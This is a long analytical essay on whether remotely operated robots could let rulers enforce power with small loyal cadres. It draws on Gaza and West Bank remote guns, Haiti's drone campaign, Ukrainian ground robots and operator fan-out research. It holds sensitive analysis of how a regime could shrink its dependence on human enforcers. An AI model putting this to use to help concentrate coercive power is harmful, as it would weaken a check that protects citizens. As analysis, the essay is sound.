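# Remotely operated robots and small loyal cadres: could rulers enforce their will with fewer people?

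## What is enforcement by remote control, and why might it need fewer people?

Enforcement by remote control is the use of robots, driven or supervised from elsewhere, for work that soldiers, police officers and guards otherwise do in person: patrolling streets, watching crowds, searching buildings, and threatening or hurting people who disobey. No government has yet policed a city mainly this way, but robots already do some police work. New York's police operate remote-controlled ground robots such as Digidog and PackBot, which NYPD's *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026) classes as tactical equipment. The Chinese city of Hangzhou has had robots on traffic duty since May 2026.

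Remotely operated robots matter politically because they might replace enforcers, the people who apply or threaten force on a ruler's behalf. Rulers have always needed many of them. If robots let one person do the work of ten, a ruler might get by with a cadre, a small group chosen for loyalty and trusted with control of force. That could happen well before robots can do the work without human control, so this worry is different from the familiar one about killer robots, and possibly more immediate. It may also be wrong, because robots need drivers, minders and mechanics, any of whom can refuse too.

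### The ladder of control

How many people a robot needs depends on how much of its work a person still has to do. Engineers describe this with scales of control. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) collects scales from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the International Maritime Organization, a British marine industry group and others, and they differ even in the number of levels. Four levels are enough to describe police work.

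AnBot, a warhead-shaped security robot from China's National Defense University, went on display in Chongqing in April 2016. Suppose the police want it to keep a public square empty after curfew.

In teleoperation, the lowest level of autonomy, a person drives the robot. As NIST defines the term, the operator sees through the robot's sensors and either moves its parts directly or continuously gives it small goals. The operator makes every decision, including which way to turn, whom to approach, whether to give a warning, and whether to use the robot's electric weapon. This takes the operator's full attention, so the operator ratio, the number of machines for each operator on duty, is 1:1. The ruler still needs as many enforcers as before, although they no longer have to be in the square.

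The next level of autonomy is supervisory control. The operator tells AnBot to circle the square and flag anyone in it, then turns to another screen while the robot steers itself. The human still chooses the route, judges each alert and orders any force. The real AnBot worked roughly like this. It could patrol by itself, but its control staff had to set off its "electrically charged riot control tool", as the state newspaper People's Daily called it, quoted in Hong Kong Free Press' *China’s Dalek-like anti-riot security robot attracts widespread ridicule* (2016). Nextgov's *Chinese Government Unveils ‘Security Robot’ to Squelch Riots* (2016) also describes the weapon as outside the robot's autonomous functions, and the law review article *Policing Police Robots* describes a mechanical arm that could grab people when a remote operator gave the command.

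In remote assistance, the robot runs the whole patrol and contacts a distant person only when its software cannot settle something, such as whether someone on a bench is defying the curfew or having a heart attack. The person decides only the questions the robot sends. No armed police robot is known to work this way, but robotaxis do every day. AVSC (2023), an industry best-practice document for automated vehicles, defines remote assistance as guidance "without direct control of the vehicle". In *Advice, not control* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo reported about 70 assistance staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars if the whole fleet were out at once. The staff answer requests rather than watching the cars continuously, and the driving software can reject their answers.

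"Advice" understates what these people do, though. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) describes a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant. The report also found that Tesla's assistants can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, which is teleoperation. A company can keep staff for both advice and teleoperation, and switch between the two from minute to minute.

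At the highest level, full autonomy, AnBot would carry out the whole task, including the use of force, with no operator. People would still have decided beforehand which square it would patrol, during which hours, who counts as a violator, and how much electricity to use. NIST's definition of full autonomy also includes this human role, since the machine accomplishes an assigned mission "within a defined scope".

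A robot usually operates at more than one level of control. The British code of practice that the National Academies quote warns that levels of control may differ for different functions aboard the same vessel. On land, AnBot moved by itself but needed a person to operate its weapon. According to CP24's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), Hangzhou's traffic robots move between preset positions from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. without remote control, pick out e-bike riders without helmets and issue the warning themselves, while police teams monitor and dispatch them from a central platform. So software already chooses which citizen to confront, but the robots carry no gun and cannot arrest a rider who ignores them. When a maker or a police chief calls a patrol robot autonomous, it matters whether they mean its use of force or only its movement.

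The British code also distinguishes between two arrangements that leave a human in charge. In one, the machine acts only if the operator permits it. In the other, it announces what it is about to do and goes ahead unless the operator objects in time. If AnBot's operator froze or walked away, the first arrangement would prevent the shock, but the second would allow it. Doing nothing is usually the least dangerous way to refuse an order, and a veto system removes that option even if the number of operators stays the same.

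Armies recognised long ago that more autonomous robots could need fewer operators. At a 2004 workshop summarised in the National Research Council's *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005), Charles Shoemaker of the US Army Research Laboratory listed "increased span of control (one on many)" among the motives for autonomy. The laboratory's experimental vehicles drove themselves about 88 percent of the time over 600 kilometres of test runs, and human interventions lasted one to three minutes. Any saving in operators would depend on their supervising other vehicles between interventions.

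### Why rulers need enforcers, and what refusal costs them

When a ruler orders a square cleared, the order passes through commanders and sergeants to hundreds of people with batons, and any of these people can fail to carry it out. This is called defection, and it ranges from staying in barracks to changing sides. The possibility of defection constrains even rulers whose troops have never refused an order. They have to pay their troops, keep their officers content, and be careful about giving orders that the troops might refuse.

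The philosopher Hannah Arendt made this dependence central to her account of politics. "No government exclusively based on the means of violence has ever existed," she wrote in *On Violence*. *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (Hannah Arendt Center, 2013) reprints and discusses the passage. Even a totalitarian ruler whose main instrument is torture, she argued, needs the secret police and its informers. She allowed one possible exception, robot soldiers, which would remove the human factor and might let "one man with a push button" destroy whomever he pleased. She took this prospect seriously partly because others had told her it was close. *Reflections on Violence* (Arendt, 1969) repeats their forecast, now more than half a century old, that robot soldiers would displace human ones "within a very few years".

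Her exception, however, allows only for a ruler who needs the secret police or one who has the button. Roger Berkowitz, writing about drones for the Arendt Center, pointed out that somebody must still build, program and maintain the machines, so "no tyrant is fully autonomous". But he thought programmers and electricians could justify their jobs to themselves far more easily than soldiers and secret agents could justify arresting and killing dissenters. He gave no cases to support this judgement about human nature, but if he is right, machines could make refusal a weaker check on rulers even while many people remain involved.

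### Roff's argument and the comment under it

In March 2016 Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons, brought the problem into the arms control debate, which mostly concerned war between states. In a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, she asked what authoritarian regimes would do with autonomous weapons at home.

She argues that the weapons will spread if nobody checks their development, and that governments that cannot build them will buy them, openly or on a black market. Authoritarian governments, in her view, will have a strong reason to buy them for domestic use. Leaders ordinarily survive by supplying goods to the people whose support they need, whom political scientists call the winning coalition. A leader who could automate monitoring and repression, with weapons linked to systems that track movements, online activity and faces, would not have to reward the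 repressors with money or status, because they would be machines. The leader could also turn the weapons on the coalition, whose members would then give their support out of fear.

Roff raised two objections to her own case. The first is that leaders need large bureaucracies as well as weapons, and bureaucracies consist of people who expect something in return. She granted this, but replied that every system of oppression so far has relied on human beings to do the terrorising, and that humans are "easily corruptible, insincere, jealous, and fickle", so the past is a poor guide to a system without them. Her reply is fair, but it covers only the people who inflict violence, and not those who staff the tax office or the power company. The second objection is that populations eventually rise against constant surveillance and terror. She replied only that they might or might not, depending on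 the regime's resources, foreign aid and technology, and that even a few successful regimes would attract imitators. The post is an argument from incentives, and she called several of its steps hypotheticals. It also depends on fully autonomous weapons, a case that the research group Forethought later took up in its report on AI-enabled coups.

In a comment beneath the post, a reader (unnamed in the blog's copy) suggested more modestly that "less distant versions" could shrink the loyalist force a regime needs to survive. Even if riot-control robots still require a good deal of human supervision, the supervisors might suit a ruler better than riot police do, for four reasons given in the comment.

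Rulers might need fewer remote operators than police on the ground, and their superiors could watch them more closely. A policeman in a side street can fire over the crowd's heads and report that he did his best, but a remote operator's commands pass through a computer that can store each one with the video the operator was watching. Operators could also sit together in a small number of places, where "a few armed loyalists could manage many unarmed remote operators". A riot squad that changes sides takes its weapons with it, whereas guards can replace an unarmed operator who does the same.

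The comment's remaining reason, that the operators are "less willing to sacrifice themselves in combat", is ambiguous, but both readings favour the ruler. It could mean that the job no longer requires such willingness, so a ruler can recruit people who would never face a mob for him. It could also mean that people hired for desk work are less likely to risk their lives in a mutiny. Both readings depend on the operators being out of physical danger. Their safety removes fear of the crowd as a motive for refusing orders, but they may still refuse because they don't want to hurt the people in it.

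Using remotely operated robots might change how rulers use violence as well as how many people they need. The commenter thought robots could suppress protests without creating "powerful symbols", because no officer's life would be at stake and the machines could hold back longer and rely more on nonlethal force. The ACLU, the American civil liberties organisation, has argued that overuse is inevitable when tools let people use force remotely and at no risk to themselves. "Inevitable" is a strong word, but both predictions could be right, because a regime could use force far more often and still create fewer martyrs if that force was milder.

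### Two claims that can fail separately

The comment conflates two claims. The first is that remote control cuts the number of people a ruler needs to enforce his will, and the second is that the people who remain are easier to keep loyal.

Either claim can hold without the other. If a regime replaces 500 riot police with 500 teleoperators in one guarded compound, it needs as many people as before, but it may be more secure. If it instead replaces them with 20 supervisors who run 25 robots each, it needs far fewer people. Each supervisor then has fewer colleagues but can have more leverage. When one riot policeman in 500 walks out, the ruler loses 0.2 percent of the force. When one supervisor in 20 walks out, the ruler loses 5 percent until he finds a replacement.

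Any estimate of how many people remote enforcement needs has to include operators on every shift, repair crews, the guards who protect the machines, and the officers who make the arrests that the machines cannot. It should also be based on the hour of greatest demand. Robotaxis seldom all need help at the same moment, but in a riot every robot in the square may need a decision at once. In that case, the ratio of operators to robots from a quiet week would not show how many operators are needed.

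Patrol robots have so far given little support to the idea that rulers could enforce their will with fewer people. 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* reported at least 21 deployments of security robots since 2015, of which at least 13 had ended by mid-2026. San Antonio's airport tried one for a month in 2024, then turned down a year's lease at $21,000, about half what a human guard earns, because the robot struggled with badges and did not respond efficiently to door alarms. Knightscope, the company with the most contracts and the most cancellations, has since bought a firm that supplies human guards. These robots were unarmed and their customers could simply stop paying, whereas a frightened ruler might put up with worse service. In Hangzhou the robots have stayed in use, and their maker credits them with more than 170,000 warnings, but a traffic officer told China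 Daily (2026) that they free police for duties that need human judgement. The force can use the labour saved to do more policing with the same number of officers.

The loyalty claim needs different evidence, about how people respond to orders they hate. It would gain support if remote crews refused, stalled or leaked less often than troops on the spot who received similar orders, or if commanders had used the recordings to catch operators who were only pretending to comply. It would lose support if a handful of operators or technicians had stopped a whole system, or had bargained by threatening to stop it. A lack of resistance among operators proves little either way if nobody has ever ordered them to fire on their neighbours.

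## Which coercive jobs are already done from a distance?

Soldiers and police officers already use remotely operated machines to watch people, keep them out of places, scatter crowds and kill. They seldom use the machines to search a building thoroughly, and public accounts describe no robot arresting a person who resisted. Most of the evidence comes from wars and military occupations, which probably makes remote force look more useful than it would be for police. An army can blow up a building it can't search safely, but police usually want the people inside alive.

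### Watching

Watching people from a distance takes only a camera, a control link and somebody to look at the screen. NPR (2016) reported that soldiers at Nahal Oz, a small Israeli base beside the Gaza Strip, watched live video of Gaza 24 hours a day. Much of what they saw was ordinary life, such as farmers with donkeys and the slow repair of a damaged house. The cameras let Israel see this without sending patrols into Gaza, but it still needed soldiers at the screens at all hours.

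Police forces do something similar with drones. Since 2018 the police in Chula Vista, California, have sent drones from rooftops to emergency calls, and many other American forces have copied them. An officer in a control room flies the drone and tells patrol officers what to expect. Sometimes the video shows that nobody needs to go. But patrol officers must still go in person to question or handcuff someone.

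The Insider's *Robots in arms* describes a tracked reconnaissance robot in Ukraine, the Plyushch, that can lie in wait for four days, watching a road. Near Kostiantynivka, Russian troops advanced in an armoured column under fog, which they expected to hamper Ukraine's aerial drones. A ground robot spotted the vehicles and relayed their position to the pilots of small explosive drones, who destroyed the column, so no Ukrainian had to go near it to find or attack it.

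### Keeping people out of a place

Israel put remotely fired machine guns on the Gaza fence in 2008. The system, called Roeh-Yoreh ("See-Fires"), is a tower with surveillance equipment and a gun. According to Middle East Eye, the army used it against Palestinians approaching the barrier. A soldier decided whether to fire, and at Nahal Oz the operators sat a couple of miles from the gun. When the guns were new, an Israeli military official quoted in Ynet's *IDF deploys new anti-terror system around Gaza* said that they would not replace soldiers on the ground or the need to charge at attackers.

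On 7 October 2023 Hamas stopped the guns' operators from shooting by attacking equipment that was out in the open, without having to reach the operators themselves. According to the Middle East Institute, its drones dropped explosives into the generators of communications towers along the border and onto some of the gun turrets, while snipers shot at surveillance cameras and exposed boxes of machine-gun ammunition. The business paper CTech also reports that armed drones hit the remotely controlled firing positions. The attackers jammed communications from the army's southern Gaza headquarters as well, so it could not raise the alarm. Thousands of attackers then crossed into Israel.

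A ruler could reasonably discount this failure when planning for unarmed crowds, but not when planning for a mutinous army brigade, which would have drones and snipers too. The guns had stood on the fence for 15 years, mostly facing individuals or small groups, and the force that disabled them had planned its attack and had drones of its own.

After the attack, Israeli Army Radio reported plans to install See-Fires at checkpoints in the occupied West Bank. The Gaza journalist Tamer Nahed says that in mid-June 2026 the Israeli army put up machine guns on cranes about 30 metres tall in the eastern areas of Gaza it controls, and that the guns fire almost continuously at tents and streets. Carroll (2026), in *Israel Installs Cranes Equipped With Unmanned Machine Guns to Kill Gazans*, puts the number of cranes at 23. The Palestinian Centre for Human Rights says it has documented several attacks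 on civilian areas with these guns, and UNICEF said one of them shot a 12-year-old girl in the chest while she was in her tent. Nahed is the only source for his claim of three deaths in two days, and Carroll's article includes no Israeli account of what the guns are for.

In 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps used a robot instead of infantry to defend an intersection that Russian troops kept trying to cross. The robot, a Droid TW 12.7, is a small tracked vehicle with a heavy machine gun. *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (Washington Technology, 2026) reports that aerial drones watched the approaches and reported movement, and an operator about 10 kilometres away fired the gun once somebody had confirmed a threat. A corps spokesperson said that the defence lasted 45 days and stopped every attempted breakthrough, and that no Ukrainians were killed.

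"Only the UGV [unmanned ground vehicle] system was present at the position," said the unit's commander, Mykola Zinkevych. But people still maintained and reloaded it every 48 hours, according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*. Charter 97's *The AFU Combat Robot Held Its Own Position For 45 Days* (2026), which relays an interview Zinkevych gave to Business Insider, places the service crew about 4 kilometres from the line of contact. Each service took about four hours at first, and two after the unit bought more batteries.

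The Insider, also citing the unit commander, reports instead that the operators sent the robot out every morning and brought it back every evening. If that is right, the robot worked 45 day shifts and did not cover the intersection at night. In either version it kept Russian soldiers from getting through, which is a military achievement, but it did not check the houses around the intersection or deal with anybody who had already slipped past. As the Atlantic Council's article points out, Ukraine still needs soldiers to clear out small groups of Russians who infiltrate a town and to hold the place afterwards.

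### Dispersing crowds

In February 2024 thousands of farmers from the Indian state of Punjab set out for Delhi to demand guaranteed crop prices. Police in the neighbouring state of Haryana stopped them at the Shambhu border crossing with concrete blocks, barbed wire and tear gas, and dropped some of the gas from drones. The drones could carry canisters over the front ranks, and their pilots chose where to release them. The farmers flew kites to try to tangle the strings in the rotors, and smothered canisters with wet sacks.

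The drones may have helped keep the march out of Haryana, but it is hard to say how much because riot police stood behind the barricades the whole time and also fired gas. The gas did not send the farmers home, and they camped at Shambhu for 13 months. The camp ended in March 2025, when Punjab's police arrived in large numbers, detained the farmers' leaders and tore down the shelters.

Israel went further in 2022, permanently mounting remote-controlled guns above two places in the West Bank. The guns could fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets at protesters. A soldier picks the target and fires from a safe distance. The weapons also affected people who were not protesting. "We don't open the window, we don't open the door," shopkeeper Hussein al Muzyeen said in an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times (2022).

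Dispersing a crowd suits remotely operated weapons better than most police work does, because they can make people leave a street without anyone touching them. But if a drone uses gas to do this, people can come back when the gas clears. The police then have to gas them again, block the road or take some of them away, and the drone can only do the gassing.

### Killing

Killing is the coercive job that machines do most completely from a distance, and Ukraine now uses ground robots for it as well as aerial drones. In late February 2026, Russian soldiers were occupying a thick-walled school in the city of Kupiansk, with nets over the windows to catch explosive drones. A company of Ukraine's Khartiia Corps attacked the school with ground robots operated from a city far from the front, according to the drone news site DroneXL, which drew on the New York Times. The robots set out at night in a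 snowstorm, which kept most Russian drones away. One fired thermobaric rockets, which are especially deadly in enclosed spaces, and forced the soldiers back from the windows. Two others then drove into or up to the building and exploded, setting off ammunition inside. The school collapsed on at least nine soldiers, and an aerial drone killed one who crawled out.

The operators destroyed that school with everyone inside, so Ukrainian troops could move in without having to fight through it room by room.

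Other attacks in 2026 followed a similar plan. Ukraine's 33rd Separate Assault Regiment sent at least two armed Droids, a bomber drone and an explosive drone against two occupied buildings and killed five Russians without exposing infantry to fire, razomua.media reported. In July an unmanned boat landed a robot with a machine gun on a Russian-held shore, where the robot engaged targets. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) calls this probably the first mission of its kind in the world. These accounts come mostly from the units that carried out the attacks, which have an incentive to publicise successes.

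Russian drones defeated a much larger assault by 28 armed robots, according to Axe (2026) in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*. Axe does not think the defeat will matter much, because Ukrainian factories are making tens of thousands of these machines and a later attempt could succeed. An army with such factories can accept these losses, but a police force with a few dozen robots probably could not.

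Police have also killed with a robot. In Dallas in July 2016, officers improvised a weapon by putting explosives on a remotely controlled bomb-disposal robot. They drove it up to a gunman who had killed five of their colleagues and detonated the explosives. Haiti's government, by contrast, regularly kills remotely in its campaign against the gangs that have taken over much of the capital, Port-au-Prince.

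Haiti's prime minister, Alix Didier Fils-Aimé, set up a task force in 2025 that attacks gangs with small drones carrying explosives. The force combines some police units with private contractors and operates outside the oversight of the National Police, according to an Associated Press report in The Republic. JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says* reports that the prime minister controls the force and that the government has not disclosed its mandate or membership to the international community. One of the contractors is Vectus Global, the company of former US Navy SEAL Erik Prince. bne IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months* reports that Vectus sent nearly 200 people to Haiti under a one-year contract. The number of them who fly drones is not public, so the 200 figure doesn't show how many operators the campaign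 needs.

Human Rights Watch counted 1,243 people killed and 738 injured in 141 operations between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The dead included 43 adults who reportedly did not belong to criminal groups and 17 children. Attacks rose from 29 between August and October to 57 between November and late January. The deadliest strike killed 57 people.

The number of civilians among the dead is uncertain, partly because it depends on who counts as a gang member. When a drone kills someone in a district that the police cannot enter, there may also be no officer to examine the body or take statements. The UN's office in Haiti said it had seen no sign of an investigation into the deaths. Il Post's *La campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang di Haiti* (2026), published in December, reports that gang members and victims' relatives speak of hundreds of civilians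 killed. Gang members have an interest in a high number, but the strikes had also continued for months after Human Rights Watch stopped counting, so this figure does not necessarily conflict with Human Rights Watch's.

Haiti's case is the closest so far to what worries people about small cadres. A head of government has a force that answers to him rather than to the ordinary police command, relies partly on foreigners he pays, and kills his own citizens in the capital by remote control. The campaign killed far more people than it injured, at least among those counted, and by March 2026 the authorities had not captured a single major gang leader, Reuters (2026) reported. Using drones did not remove all danger to the police. In August 2025 an explosive drone went off by accident at a police base and killed two officers.

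### What Ukraine's mission counts measure

The growth in missions by Ukraine's ground robots can give the impression that machines are rapidly taking over the fighting. The robots completed 2,900 missions in November 2025, more than 9,000 in March 2026, and 31,398 in October 2026 (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). They set another record in November 2026, with 31,769.

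DroneXL appears to be mistaken in describing the March missions as the work of "armed" vehicles. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*, which reports the defence ministry's November figure, says that the series counts logistics and evacuation. The robots mostly carried ammunition, food and water to the front, and brought wounded soldiers back. The elevenfold rise in such trips in a year is remarkable, but the figures do not measure how often robots shot at anyone.

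Estimates of the share of ground-robot missions that are armed vary widely. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion of ground robots, Bidochko writes that combat makes up 2 percent of the robots' tasks and logistics or evacuation about 95 percent. Major Volodymyr Rovensky, an officer at Ukraine's army command, told The Insider that 47 percent of all ground-robot missions were logistics and evacuation, about 25 percent were engineering work such as laying mines, and the rest were combat and "special objectives". Combat could therefore account for up to about 28 percent, depending on how many of the remaining missions were "special". The two breakdowns cover different units and may sort missions differently, but armed missions are a minority in both.

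A robot that delivers water to a guard post is useful to a ruler because it takes over a dangerous part of the job, but the guard still does the enforcing. We can't tell from this alone how many fewer people the ruler needs overall.

### Taking prisoners

The best-known surrender to robots happened in the Kharkiv region in July 2025. Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade sent small, remotely driven carts, each carrying 30 kilograms of explosives, towards a Russian position that had withstood several attacks by neighbouring units. An aerial drone dropped a bomb to help clear a path, and one cart drove up and exploded. As another approached, a cardboard sign reading "We want to surrender" appeared above the trench, according to the New York Times account in the Deccan Herald. Two Russian soldiers climbed out, and drones guided them to the Ukrainian lines.

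Infantry took part only after machines had carried out the attack, although the brigade announced "No infantry, no casualties" in a statement quoted in Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces use ground robots to seize enemy position, capture Russian soldiers*. The Insider reports that infantry groups were waiting about 5 kilometres away. The machines escorted two Russian soldiers to the nearest Ukrainian position, where soldiers took them prisoner. Infantry then occupied the fortification without firing a shot.

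In April 2026 Ukraine's President, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, declared that unmanned platforms alone had taken an enemy position for the first time in the war. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* noted that he did not say which operation he meant, but according to DroneXL, the video released with the announcement showed the Kharkiv assault of summer 2025. The capture he announced is therefore probably the 2025 surrender. 404 Media suggested he might instead have meant an attack by the Khartiia brigade with about 50 aerial drones and an unknown number of ground robots. In that attack, too, the brigade sent people in to secure the position, and they found Russian bodies rather than prisoners.

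Russian soldiers have now surrendered to machines many times. Three surrendered to a ground robot near Lyman in January 2026, and Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that more than 100 had surrendered to unmanned systems of all kinds that winter, according to the Lowy Institute. In the village of Ternuvate, a robot fired its machine gun at a building until the Russians inside came out with their hands up and lay down in front of the robot. Ukraine also has a programme, "I Want to Live", through which Russian soldiers can arrange by text message to meet a drone and follow it across the lines.

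In each of these cases, capture depended on the prisoners' cooperation. They left cover, showed that they were unarmed and walked where the drone led them. They had a strong reason to cooperate, since the operator could kill them if they stayed, and they evidently believed he would spare them if they came out. A police force that may not shoot people for staying put cannot make the same threat. If a protester sits down on the pavement and refuses to move, the operator of a patrol robot can talk to him, wait or hurt him, but none of these gets him into a cell.

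### Searching and detaining

Police already send robots into buildings to look for gunmen and bombs, and a camera on tracks can check a hallway well enough. A proper search is harder, because somebody has to open cupboards, move furniture, climb into the attic and go through people's pockets. A robot may not even reach the right room. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary that warns against reading too much into Zelenskyy's announcement of the capture, notes that infantry can climb, jump and wade past obstacles that stop wheels and tracks. Control links are another weakness. One Ukrainian officer quoted by the Lowy Institute said that in some conditions robots failed to reach their destination four times out of five, because of Russian drones and rough ground. City streets are much easier to cross, but stairs and locked doors are common there.

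The nearest thing to remote detention is probably medical evacuation, in which a distant operator drives a robot carrying a person, though the passengers want to go. When Ukrainian soldiers sent a robot to fetch a 77-year-old woman who had fallen by the roadside, they wrote "Grandma, get in!" on it, and she did. The Insider also recounts the evacuation of a wounded soldier who, for reasons nobody understood, pulled out a grenade and held it for part of the journey. The operators could only talk to him and try to calm him down. He arrived safely, but a medic beside him could have taken the grenade away, and a police officer escorting an unwilling prisoner would have to intervene physically like that all the time.

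Remote force is better at confining people where they already are. Fatma Daama, a resident of Jabalia in northern Gaza, described one such incident in voice messages for NPR's *Eyewitnesses in Gaza say Israel is using sniper drones to shoot Palestinians* (2024). She said a small armed drone started shooting at her when she went to her door for a better phone signal, and she had to go back inside. If her account is accurate, the drone's operator was keeping her in her home without a guard at the door, much as the West Bank guns kept the shopkeeper behind closed windows. An entire neighbourhood could be confined this way, at least until people ran out of food or decided to risk going out.

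Remote control works best when the machine only has to see, hit or frighten people, and worst when someone has to handle them physically, as is nearly always necessary to arrest a suspect who does not cooperate. This could make a government with many drones and few police more violent, because killing a suspect would be easier than questioning him. Such a government could clear a square or keep a district indoors with a small number of operators. It would still need officers willing to go to people's homes and take them away if it wanted to find the organisers of a protest and put them on trial.

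## How many machines can one operator run?

One person can look after dozens of machines that seldom need help, but may manage only one robot in a hostile crowd. The number depends mainly on how long a robot can work usefully after each command and how long the operator needs to give the next one. Both times change with what is happening around the robot, so a ruler with enough operators for an ordinary day can have far too few during an uprising.

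### The fan-out equation

The computer scientists Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), use "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can control at the same time. They estimate it with a simple equation:

FO = AT / IT

FO is the fan-out. AT, the activity time, is how long a robot stays effective after a command. IT, the interaction time, is how long the operator must spend on that robot, including the time to notice that it needs attention, work out what it was doing and decide what it should do next.

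To derive the equation, suppose an operator has N identical robots and deals with them in turn, spending IT seconds on each. Each robot then gets a new command every N × IT seconds. If that is longer than AT, the robots run out of useful work before the operator gets back to them. Keeping them all busy therefore requires N × IT to be no more than AT, so the operator can run at most AT / IT robots without leaving any idle.

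Suppose a robot patrolling empty streets after a curfew can work for 600 seconds after each command, and the operator needs 60 seconds to check on it and send it somewhere else. One person can run 600/60 = 10 of these robots. In front of a hostile crowd, someone may sit down in the robot's way or throw a coat over its camera at any moment. If a command is out of date after 20 seconds, and the operator, working much faster, takes 20 seconds to give the next one, one person can run 20/20 = 1 robot.

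The operator in the crowd decides three times as fast as the one on patrol but controls a tenth as many robots. If each decision took a minute, as it does on patrol, the fan-out would be one third, and even a robot with its own full-time operator would be idle most of the time.

Olsen and Wood give driving as an example of low fan-out. A driver can't safely ignore a car for more than a moment, so its activity time is barely longer than its interaction time, and one person can drive only one car. A factory robot has high fan-out because it may take a day to set up but then runs for days or months. A police robot can be like the car or the factory robot, depending on the street it patrols.

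To test the equation, the researchers had students steer simulated robots through mazes to find targets. Some of the first volunteers took their pay without trying very hard, so the researchers held races with cash prizes. Eight contestants raced at a time, each with 18 robots. The researchers used three kinds of robot with identical controls. The table shows how many robots contestants kept moving on average.

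| What the robot does at an obstacle | Maze with 35% obstacles | Maze with 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off and keeps trying | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a way around it | 5.11 | 9.09 |

Better software more than tripled the fan-out in both mazes, so a ruler who buys smarter robots can employ fewer operators. The planning robots saved the most labour, but they also had the largest drop in fan-out in the harder maze, at 44 percent, compared with 21 percent for the simplest robots. A demonstration on an easy course could therefore greatly overstate how many smart robots one operator could run in a riot.

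Tripling the speed of the simplest robots also cut the fan-out, from 2.54 to 0.89, which means that contestants couldn't keep even one robot going all the time. Real robots would probably need more attention, because the simulated ones never crashed or broke down, and people leave a machine alone for longer if they trust it.

### Robots that wait for attention

The basic equation assumes that the operator reaches each robot just as it needs a new command. In practice two robots may get stuck at the same moment, or one may get stuck without the operator noticing. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, test a version that allows for this, which they credit to an earlier paper by Cummings and Mitchell:

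FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

NT, the neglect time, is how long the robot works while the operator attends to something else. WT is how long it waits for attention. The 1 stands for the robot the operator is dealing with, assuming it keeps working meanwhile.

On the curfew patrol, a robot works alone for 540 of its 600 seconds. With no waiting, the fan-out is 540/60 + 1 = 10, as before. If robots wait for 30 seconds on average, the fan-out drops to 540/90 + 1 = 7.

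Robots wait much longer as their operator gets busier. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, where requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, the average wait is IT × u / (1 − u), where IT is the average time a request takes and u is the share of the operator's time spent on requests. If requests take a minute on average, robots wait an average of one minute when the operator is busy half the time and nine minutes when the operator is busy 90 percent of the time. The model overstates the wait in a small fleet, because a robot that is already waiting doesn't send another request. Still, an operator with ten patrol robots would have no spare time, so ten is the maximum and a sensible police chief would assign fewer.

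Crandall and Cummings asked twelve people to run two, four, six or eight simulated robots, which had eight minutes to collect objects from a maze before it "blew up". To pick up an object, the operator had to find a city on a map, a stand-in for identifying something on video. People collected more objects as the team grew to six robots, but not beyond that. With six or eight, they also left more robots behind in the maze. Overall, they did best with about four to six. As the number of robots rose, they also got worse at choosing which one to help next.

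None of the four prediction methods the researchers tried consistently got this result right. The equation with waiting time gave steady answers, but they were too low. The predictions failed partly because people change how they work when they have more robots. Participants with two robots paid close attention to their routes, while those with eight concentrated on the overall plan and left each robot alone for longer. The fan-out equation is useful for explaining why a crowd is harder to handle than an empty street, but a government shouldn't rely on it to decide exactly how many operators to hire.

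### What one operator has managed in tests

Checking that machines are working is much easier than using them to watch people. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) tested experienced military operators in a simulated control room. When operators only had to monitor the health of the drones, such as their engines and communications, one person could handle about 15, but only after several improvements to the display. With the original paper checklist, operators found five drones exhausting within an hour.

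The researchers then gave ten operators three drones each, and asked them to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Each test lasted four minutes and contained eight events. Seven of the ten gave up before the end. These are ordinary police jobs and the operators were professionals, so the result is evidence against the idea that one officer could run a whole district's drones.

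Ground robots can need even more people. In another test by Porat and colleagues, a robot moved along a border fence at 7 kilometres an hour while its operators looked for obstacles and hazards. When one person drove and another watched the fence, they missed 2 percent of the hazards on it and took 3 seconds to spot one. People who did both jobs alone missed 5 percent and took 9 seconds, though only three people tried this. A person who didn't have to drive could watch the cameras of five robots almost as well as those of one.

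One operator can run somewhat more robots if the robots find their own way. *One-Control Many*, from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, describes a system designed to let one operator control three to six ground and aerial vehicles, and lists law enforcement among its applications. The operator asks for a result, such as a camera pointed at a target, and the software works out the movements. *One-Control Many* gives no test results, so the figure is better read as a design goal than as evidence.

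There is some practical support for the idea that one operator can run several machines. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a competition in which robots searched tunnels and caves, and its rules allowed only one person to communicate with each team's robots. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) describes a team that typically aimed to deploy four to six ground robots. The team borrowed ideas for the supervisor's screen from strategy games such as Age of Empires, and wrote software to schedule the roughly 60 tasks involved in setting up and deploying four robots. In the final, the supervisor also had a pit crew of four, because lifting a single robot took at least two people.

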